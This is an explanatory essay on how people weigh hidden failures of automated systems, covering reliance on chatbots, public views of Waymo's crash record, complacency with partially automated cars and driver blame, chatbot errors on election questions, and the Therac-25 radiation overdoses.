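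Many AI users are in this position, because they have read that chatbots "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, and also use them regularly. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who said they distrusted AI because of hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. One said AI was their only option when they were stuck at 2 a.m. That student may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it for lack of an alternative, so heavy use does not prove that users underweight the risk.

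Other recent studies of AI give the prediction mixed support. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, as expected if they learn from the failures they see. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks did not significantly affect how much they relied on it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports results that do not fit the simple prediction. Wrong AI advice misled people who had used AI before 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people who had not. The experienced users were also slightly less likely to accept the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong (47.1% against 51.0%). They seem to have been more sceptical in general, perhaps because they had already caught AI making mistakes. They may also have differed from the other participants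 before they ever used AI.

All of this evidence is indirect. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews find no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance on AI, especially over repeated use. Researchers could test the gap directly by telling one group how often an AI tool fails and letting another find out by using it. They would also need to vary how many of the failures users can notice.

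## Why do people want self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers?

Driverless cars are a good case for studying overreaction to hidden failures because most people know them only from the news, and researchers can compare what people believe with records of crashes and miles driven. Surveys find that most people would refuse to ride in one unless it were much safer than an average driver. Some of this reluctance comes from mistaken beliefs about the cars, and perhaps about people's own driving. The rest is harder to call a mistake, partly because nobody can yet show from death counts alone that the cars kill fewer people.

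### What people ask of a car and of a taxi driver

For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies and registered their predictions in advance. In the first study, 1,745 people imagined taking a ride with Uber or Lyft, half in a self-driving car and half with a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. Each person used a slider to set the minimum level of safety they would accept, where 0 meant as many accidents as the average driver, 50 meant half as many, and 100 meant none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

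Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Someone who believes this has no safety reason to switch to a car that avoids only half of accidents. The higher people rated their own driving, the more safety they wanted from the car, and this self-rating was a better predictor of the safety they wanted than age or gender.

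Most drivers can be safer than average, so an answer of 66% isn't necessarily conceited. Suppose 10 out of 100 drivers cause 46 of the group's 100 crashes. The other 90 cause the remaining 54, or 0.6 each, so 90% of drivers cause 40% fewer crashes than average. The first study also gave people no way to say that they drove worse than average.

The second study, with 896 people, dealt with both problems by asking participants to rank themselves among all US drivers. If everyone had answered accurately, the median would have been the 50th percentile. It was the 76th, so people were overrating themselves. At nearly every level of safety, they were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver. The exception was the bottom of the scale, where 19 people would accept a self-driving car that was among the worst drivers in the country and only one would accept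 such a human. Shariff and colleagues suspect the 19 were enthusiasts.

The wording of the second study may have raised some answers. Participants read an explanation of safety as a percentage reduction in the risk of death, then gave their answer as a percentile on a scale whose top was labeled "Only if it were 100% safe". Some people who chose the top may have meant a car that never crashes, which is a much stronger demand than a car that outperforms every human driver.

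In the third study, 1,925 online workers wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. People therefore expect a lot of anyone who drives them, but their standard is about 11 percentage points higher for a machine. They may expect a lot in both cases partly because passengers give up control. Shariff and colleagues cite a review that found people trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over its decisions.

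The third study also tested whether overconfidence causes the demand for safety. Half the participants read that most people think they are better than average at many things, including driving. This lowered their ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they required less safety from human drivers. The level of safety they required from self-driving cars did not change significantly.

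This result weakens the explanation based on overconfidence. If people wanted a very safe car because they thought they were very safe drivers, a humbler view of their driving should have lowered the requirement. The link in the first two studies may partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers on any slider. Other evidence still points to overconfidence. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Agarwal and De Freitas that people preferred less automation for themselves than for others because they rated their own driving highly. It also describes experiments by Liu and colleagues (2020), in which people wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before they would accept them.

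People may also resent being harmed by something meant to protect them, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, while the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People willingly chose the first, although it left them almost twice as likely to come to harm if both kinds of harm were equally bad. A car advertised as a lifesaver could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

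### What the crash records show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis in several US cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

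The comparison probably doesn't overstate Waymo's safety, because the human figures include only crashes in police records, and about half of all crashes are never recorded there. But it relies on the researchers' judgement of what people would report, and on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars. This is evidence against another possible objection, that driverless cars brake oddly and cause other people to hit them. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

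Waymo's own figures, released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It also estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo, against about 58 for human drivers. Chance has a large effect on a count as small as three, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is still 85% to 99%. Waymo's count could rise, because the company doesn't include a crash in this category until it has the police report.

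The two sources agree closely on injury crashes overall but differ on individual cities, where they also measure different things.

| City | IIHS: crashes people would report to police | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Waymo had driven few miles in Austin during the IIHS study, so that result means little. San Francisco is more puzzling, because it has the smallest clear advantage in one column and the largest in the other. Minor crashes may be common there even though injuries are rare. Waymo also adjusts its figures for human drivers to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and its data extend 18 months later. A single national percentage hides these differences and does not cover places where the cars have not driven.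 Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo acknowledges that none of its cities gets much snow.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver might doubt that the comparison applies to them. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, but we can use the self-ratings from the first survey. The median participant thought they avoided 66% of the average driver's injury crashes. A driver who really did would have 34 for every 100 that the average driver has, while Waymo would have 19 on the IIHS figures. Even that driver would be safer with Waymo in these cities, at least from injury.

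### What people believed in 2026

Few people seem to know or accept this record. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 65% said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% said the driverless car was safer. For a car the respondents drove themselves, the figures were 72% and 8%.

The small difference between those answers suggests that people didn't reject driverless cars mainly because they overrated their own driving. If they had, many would have ranked the driverless car above the average driver but below themselves. Hardly anyone did, and most people thought even an average driver was safer than the driverless car.

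This belief conflicts with Waymo's record on crashes and injuries, but the survey did not name a company or a city. Respondents may have been thinking of a car from a company that publishes no mileage, or of a snowy road. The most cautious answer was "not sure", which 15% chose. Respondents were more optimistic about driverless cars 50 years from now, when 34% expected the average driver to be safer and 30% expected the driverless car to be.

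The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed people who live where Waymo operates. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Yet 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a driver. So people in Los Angeles see an advantage in having no stranger at the wheel, but they doubt that the cars are safe from crashes. The results do not show whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or feared how other drivers would react to it.

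News coverage probably contributes to these doubts. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* notes that every robotaxi crash makes headlines, while Americans report more than 15,000 ordinary crashes to the police every day. Even accurate coverage can mislead if it gives the number of crashes without the miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although its crash rate per mile fell.

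People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 40% of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had never tried it. Some of this difference must come from nervous people choosing not to ride.

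Riding in self-driving cars may also reassure people without teaching them much about the risk. Waymo's figures show about one serious crash every 90 million miles. A passenger who has taken 100 five-mile trips without incident has covered 500 miles, far too few to indicate how likely a serious injury is. She may be right to feel safe, but the evidence for that comes from published crash data, which she may not have read.

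### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

The argument that it is a harmful bias to demand very safe self-driving cars rests largely on a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. As Shariff and colleagues summarise it, the report compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Over 30 years, allowing them at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, because the cars would start saving lives sooner and data from real roads would help engineers improve them faster.

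Most of that benefit has to come from the cars becoming safer over time. Rafe and Das cite an official estimate of 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, they would prevent about 3,700 deaths a year, or 110,000 over 30 years. Saving several hundred thousand lives would therefore require much safer cars, and anyone who doubts that early use speeds up progress has a reason to doubt the estimate of lives saved.

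People would also have to use the cars, and Shariff and colleagues worry that few would ride in one that was only slightly safer than average. They also worry that early accidents could turn the public against the technology for years. But they asked people whether they would ride, while RAND's estimate is about what governments should allow. A person can reasonably decline a ride and still want others to have the choice. In YouGov's survey, 31% supported allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 51% opposed it.

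The argument against waiting is stronger now than it was in 2017, at least where Waymo already operates, because the choice there is about a service with about 80% fewer injury crashes rather than a car that is 10% safer. Refusing that service means accepting more injuries, unless people use it in place of safer kinds of travel or travel much more.

### Shared faults and people who never agreed

One reason to want a wide margin of safety is that a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet at once, whereas a human driver who falls asleep endangers one car. A good safety record gives limited reassurance about this risk, because the company may since have replaced the software that was on the road. Waymo combines the miles from many software versions because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. It relies on separate tests before releasing each new version.

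Suppose driverless cars did all the driving in the United States and reduced deaths by 80%, saving about 29,000 lives a year. If a faulty update killed 1,000 people before engineers stopped it, the cars would still save about 28,000 lives that year. As with nuclear power, people may still object to so many deaths at once.

But a higher safety threshold is a poor way to prevent shared faults. A car that is on average 95% safer than a human driver can still receive a bad update. Releasing updates to a few cars first, and giving a regulator the power to stop the fleet, would reduce the danger more directly. People who worry mainly about shared faults therefore have more reason to support oversight than to keep the cars off the road until their average crash rate falls further.

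Unlike passengers, pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to be near a driverless taxi. They feel about as uneasy as passengers do. In TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a survey of 8,567 people, 22.0% felt comfortable walking or cycling near an automated vehicle and 24.7% felt comfortable riding alone in one. YouGov found that 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to meet at a crossing, while 11% thought a driverless car was safer.

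Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are much safer for bystanders, with 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, but legislators have had a century to set the rules for human driving, and a company that tests its product on public streets earns money from a risk that other people share. Those people can accept that the risk is small, or even that it has fallen, and still want a say in who imposes it. Their objection supports a public decision about whether the cars may operate, but not any particular safety threshold. It also gives a passenger who chooses to ride no reason to demand a safer car.

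### Too few deaths to compare

Injury crashes are common enough to give a firm comparison, but deaths are not. Waymo gives total US driving in 2022 as 3.2 trillion miles. Dividing the 36,640 deaths of 2025 by that distance gives about 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers at that rate would be expected to cause:

271.3 million × (36,640 / 3.2 trillion) ≈ 3.1 deaths

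Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful test. InsideEVs reports that Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes but gives no number. Since Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, the number of fatal crashes is probably between one and three. The table shows what each count would imply, assuming one death per fatal crash.

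| Fatal Waymo crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate | Waymo's true rate, as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.08 to 2.3 |
| 3 | 62% | 0.2 to 2.8 |

Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes. That record is consistent with the cars being anywhere from 92% less deadly than human drivers to more than twice as deadly. Even a record of no deaths would have been only moderately strong evidence that they are safer, because human drivers would have a 4.5% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

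The figure of 3.1 is also rough. It may be too high, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. It may also be too low, because a death counts against Waymo whenever one of its cars is in the crash, whoever caused it, but the national rate counts each death once even when two human drivers collide. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If fatal crashes did too, the expected number of deaths would rise to about 5.6, and human drivers would still have an 8% chance of two or fewer.

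Other evidence makes a higher death rate unlikely. Waymo's figures show a drop of about 95% in serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones. The cars could have a higher death rate than human drivers only if their few serious crashes were exceptionally deadly. Death counts have not proved that the cars are less deadly, but this lack of proof is not evidence that they are more deadly.

The safer the cars are, the sooner death counts become useful. If they cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, one billion miles should be enough, since human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance and Waymo about two. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would pass a billion in early 2030. A car that was only 10% less deadly would need about 30 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing a statistically clear difference, more than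 100 times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. A regulator who demanded proof from deaths alone before allowing such a car on the road would never get it, because the car could drive that far only if it were already in wide use.

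## Why do people trust machines they are supposed to watch?

Americans have become less comfortable with the idea of a driverless taxi and more trusting of partly automated (Level 2) cars, which steer themselves while a human driver keeps watch. Yet crash records favour Waymo's driverless cars, while researchers have found no clear sign that partial automation prevents crashes, and many of its regular users stop watching the road. People who rely on chatbots can also stop checking the answers, and a chatbot's mistakes are easier to miss because they rarely lead to anything as noticeable as a crash.

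### Growing trust in Level 2

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American Automobile Association (AAA), surveyed drivers every year from 2019 to 2025 and reports the results in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* (2026). Each year, about 2,000 drivers watched a video explaining the levels of automation and then answered the same questions. Over time, more drivers said they would feel safest in a Level 2 car, more trusted Level 2 to help avoid a crash, and fewer had serious concerns about it. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell, and so did comfort with robotaxis.

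The survey defined a robotaxi as a ride-hailing car that can drive itself anywhere at any time. No such car exists, so the answers do not show what drivers think of Waymo's service, which operates at Level 4. In 2025, 80.6% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car might malfunction, compared with 47.2% for a Level 2 car.

Some individual drivers also changed their minds. The foundation had answers from 316 drivers at both the start and end of the period. Based on its percentages, the number who would be most comfortable owning a Level 2 car rose from 76 to 100, while the number who preferred Level 4 or 5 fell from 107 to 80. This small group may not represent the country.

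Drivers may prefer a car with a steering wheel because they want to stay in control, or because they think a human and a machine together will catch more hazards than either would alone. Neither reason is an error about probability, but the second is sound only if the human keeps watching. Drivers seem partly aware of this, since 44.0% were seriously concerned that people would rely too much on Level 2.

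### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A car with partial automation usually also has crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, which act only when danger arises. Partial automation works continuously once the driver switches it on. IIHS (2024) describes attempts to separate the effects of the two in studies of Nissan and BMW cars.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS and analyses insurance claims, found that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. Results for BMWs were similar.

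Better headlights, or something else about the cars or their buyers, probably explain why police records show fewer rear-end crashes for Nissan Rogues with partial automation. Rogues with warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had partial automation did so 62% less often. Jessica Cicchino, who led the analysis, found the same extra reduction on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights.

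The records in these studies did not include whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better. The lack of evidence that partial automation prevents crashes also does not show that it causes them. The evidence for crash avoidance features is much stronger. According to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), a study of Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023 again found that these features reduce insurance claims, and that the benefit grows as carmakers combine them.

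Drivers who trust a Level 2 car to help avoid a crash may therefore be right that it does, but credit partial automation for protection that comes from emergency braking. The mistake matters because partial automation gives drivers a reason to look away, while emergency braking doesn't change what they have to do.

### How good performance wears down checking

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less when it has usually worked. It tends to build gradually. A driver whose car has held its lane for weeks glances at a phone. Nothing happens, so the next glance lasts a little longer. Eventually the system fails to detect a hazard while the driver is looking away. If there is no crash, the driver may never know about the hazard, so nothing corrects the habit.

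Drivers can also lose track of the road unintentionally. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that minds wander during monotonous supervision, and that drivers who have lost track of the traffic need time to take it in again. In an emergency, they may not have enough time.

The description-experience gap predicts that people will underweight a rare failure after months of trouble-free use. A driver's confidence also makes a harmful failure more likely, whereas confidence had no effect on the odds in the gambling experiments that showed the gap.

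Suppose a car overlooks a stopped vehicle once every 20,000 miles, and an alert driver catches 99 out of 100 of these failures. One failure then gets past both of them every two million miles. An upgrade makes the failures ten times rarer, one every 200,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 70 out of 100. Now one gets past both of them about every 670,000 miles, three times as often as before. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the upgraded system on has a 94% chance of seeing no failure in a given year, so from their own experience, the upgrade would seem to have made them safer.

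*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies that IIHS conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how drivers' habits changed over a month. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo and ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with partial automation on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups of drivers became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, so drivers don't always need to see the system perform well for weeks before they stop paying attention.

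In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla a total of about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and in about half of these cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% as drivers learned how soon they had to nudge the wheel. Around the time of each alert, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first. Counting only escalated warnings would therefore have given the false impression that they were becoming more attentive.

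A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 involved both an inattentive driver and a limit of the car's automation that the driver had little chance of knowing about. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The navigation screen had probably distracted the Ford's driver.

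Ford had designed the cruise control so that when the car was travelling above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors had already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this design because road signs and bridges might otherwise cause sudden braking. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit. A driver who had felt the car slow down behind moving traffic hundreds of times would have had no reason to suspect the limit. The car also had separate emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to react reliably to a stationary vehicle at that speed at night.

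The car also monitored the driver's eyes, but it warned the driver only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds. At 75 mph, the car would have travelled 550 feet by then. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could spend most of a minute looking away without triggering a warning.

### What names and advertising add

Many drivers who regularly use partial automation are comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners who routinely used one of three Level 2 systems. The share who were comfortable doing this was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many said they had needed to take over suddenly, sometimes while doing something they were not supposed to do.

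IIHS suspects that marketing contributed to these differences. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name Autopilot suggests the systems that fly airliners, while "Assist" sounds more modest. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in a 2023 AAA survey expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. In the same survey, 68% were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles. Some people who fear self-driving cars may therefore believe that cars already on sale can drive themselves.

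The owners' answers are weak evidence about the effect of names, though. Super Cruise has no "pilot" in its name and had the highest figure, while ProPILOT Assist had the lowest. Super Cruise was also the only one of the three that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. ProPILOT Assist stayed on when drivers made small steering corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that this may help drivers stay involved. The owners differed too. For example, most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers would need to give similar drivers the same car under different names.

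### Why people blame the driver

When a supervised machine fails, usually the machine has missed the hazard and the human has not stepped in. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

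When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and they did so about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both failed to react, participants blamed the human more, by 17 points in one study and 13 in another. A machine that was driving received an average blame rating of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it did the same thing in both cases. Perceived ability does not explain this, because participants considered the human and the machine equally competent. The difference in blame did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

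Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern in the reaction to the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver had braked for a lorry crossing the road. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for this.

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people assigning blame consider how hard it was to step in. They gave 250 participants one of five stories about a car that drove itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over and crashed. Depending on the story, the driver was paying full attention, had chosen to use the entertainment system, or was daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver far more than anyone else. On a 100-point scale, they gave the manufacturer about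 56 points less blame than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to use the entertainment system.

Beckers and colleagues regard this as unreasonable, because they think people should be held less responsible the less able they are to prevent harm. But a driver who reads the news for several minutes has caused their own inability to respond, and it is reasonable to blame them for it. Their argument is stronger for drivers whose minds wandered, because supervising a car for long periods makes wandering likely and the manufacturer chose to give drivers that job.

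Blaming the driver could weaken demand for oversight of the manufacturer. If a crash seems to be one careless person's fault, other owners may assume that they would have been watching, and see little reason to worry about their own cars or complain to a regulator. A jury may also award less against the manufacturer. Awad and colleagues warn that court cases alone could therefore fail to make shared-control cars safe, and that national rules may be needed. But neither study asked participants whether they wanted the technology regulated, so the link between blaming drivers and demanding less oversight is an inference.

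People can also blame the driver and still want the maker to change the car. NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the San Antonio crash and the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. Yet it addressed its new recommendations to Ford and federal agencies, including a call for driver monitoring that detects repeated short distractions. Owners seem willing to accept such controls. In IIHS's 2022 survey, the vast majority of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful, and most respondents said locking inattentive drivers out of the system would make them feel safer.

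Public pressure also depends on someone finding out that automation was involved. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum. It learned of another fatal crash, in Philadelphia, about a month afterwards, when investigators contacted it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and the NTSB thinks differences in the cars alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. People who compare only the counts might conclude that Tesla's cars are by far the most dangerous, even though Tesla is also the best at detecting its crashes.

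### Chatbots and answers nobody checks

Using a chatbot is much like driving a Level 2 car, because the machine does most of the work and the human is supposed to catch its mistakes. Laws that rely on a person to review an AI system's decisions depend on the same kind of attention. But a chatbot's wrong answers look like its right ones, and unlike some Level 2 cars, it has no camera to monitor whether the user is checking them.

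Questions about voting are a useful test of chatbots because officials publish the correct answers to many of them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, which researches online harms, found that before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 29% of chatbot responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Most of these were only incomplete or unclear, but 12% of all responses could have seriously misled voters and affected their ability to vote. Two responses from the chatbot Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

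If each answer independently has a 12% chance of being misleading, a voter who asks three questions has a 32% chance of receiving at least one misleading answer. A voter who believes the wrong date might discover the mistake only on arriving at a closed polling station, when it is too late to correct.

Chatbot error rates vary a lot with the questions asked and what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A single wrong detail in a long answer about a candidate would count towards that figure, even if it misled nobody about how to vote. The two results therefore don't conflict, and neither is a general error rate for chatbots.

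These tests only measure the machines. To show that people trust chatbots too much, researchers also need to know how accurate people think the answers are, or how often they check them. Some people seem to check little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a voter who had used a chatbot to research candidates because he had neither the time nor the desire to do it the way he used to. The newspaper also reports that experts worry confident answers discourage people from checking.

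Some people use chatbots to do the checking. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes a 2026 poll in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to verify claims. If someone asks one chatbot to check another's answer, both may repeat the same outdated web page, and the matching answers would look like confirmation.

Experience with a chatbot can also go out of date. *AI and Elections*, by the democracy group States United, reports that Google's AI answers began to replace written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, while the group was testing the product. The change affected some topics more than others. A list of links may encourage checking, because the user has to open a source to get an answer. But someone who had learned how far to trust the summaries would have had to learn again with the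 new format.

Accepting an answer without checking is often sensible. Checking takes time, and people who verified everything a chatbot told them would lose most of the benefit of using it. How much they check should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The running time of a film probably isn't worth checking, but a voter can confirm a registration deadline on an official website in a minute or two, and an error could keep them from voting, so even a small chance of a wrong answer justifies the effort.

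### Trusting too little

People can be too complacent about machines, but they also ignore machines that could help them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites several studies in which drivers often switched Level 2 systems off or stopped using them. This probably reduces safety very little if partial automation adds no protection. Switching off emergency braking is a worse mistake, and the Fords in the two fatal crashes let drivers do that while still using hands-free steering.

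People who receive advice from AI sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject good advice, and reducing one error can increase the other. In the experiment on AI explanations described earlier, experienced users resisted wrong advice better than newcomers did, but they also accepted fewer helpful corrections.

A general warning might also make people less likely to be misled by an AI system but less likely to be corrected by it. Among the experienced users, the first effect was about twice as large as the second, in percentage points. If a warning worked the same way, and both kinds of error were equally harmful, it would improve decisions overall only if chances to be misled were more than about half as common as chances to be corrected. With a very accurate AI system, chances to be misled might be much rarer than that, and the warning would then do more harm than good.

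A warning that appears only when an answer is likely to be wrong could avoid this trade-off, but it would still have to make people check. The Tesla drivers responded to the first attention reminder in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and many then went back to what they had been doing.

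## What happens when a hidden defect in a medical device comes to light?

People have reacted too weakly to some hidden defects in medical devices and too strongly to others. In the 1980s, hospitals kept using a radiation machine after it had given several patients massive overdoses. Twenty years later, thousands of people had recalled heart devices replaced, though for many of them the surgery was probably more dangerous than the defect. In both cases, doctors and patients had to rely on manufacturers that shared what they knew late or not at all.

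### Therac-25: overdoses that nobody believed in

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had 11, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

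To produce X-rays, the Therac-25 needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one it used for electron treatment. A turntable made the strong beam safe by moving a metal target and a filter into its path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could hit the patient directly. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left most of that job to software in the Therac-25.

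In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator finished a correction within that time, part of the software could miss it, leaving the beam set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

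The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. She didn't know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door, because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose.

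The first four overdoses, including this one, happened at four different hospitals, and staff struggled to explain most of the injuries. The first patient told the technician that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Her doctors had never seen an overdose that large and at first attributed her reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. Staff in Yakima, Washington, noticed striped burns on a patient's hip and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes.

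A good record had made the machine seem safe. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with it over two years. One therapist reported about 40 error messages on some days, but they had never seemed to hurt anyone. The operator also said her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. This is the same kind of automation complacency seen in Level 2 drivers, but even an attentive operator would have had little sign of an overdose, because the screen showed an underdose.

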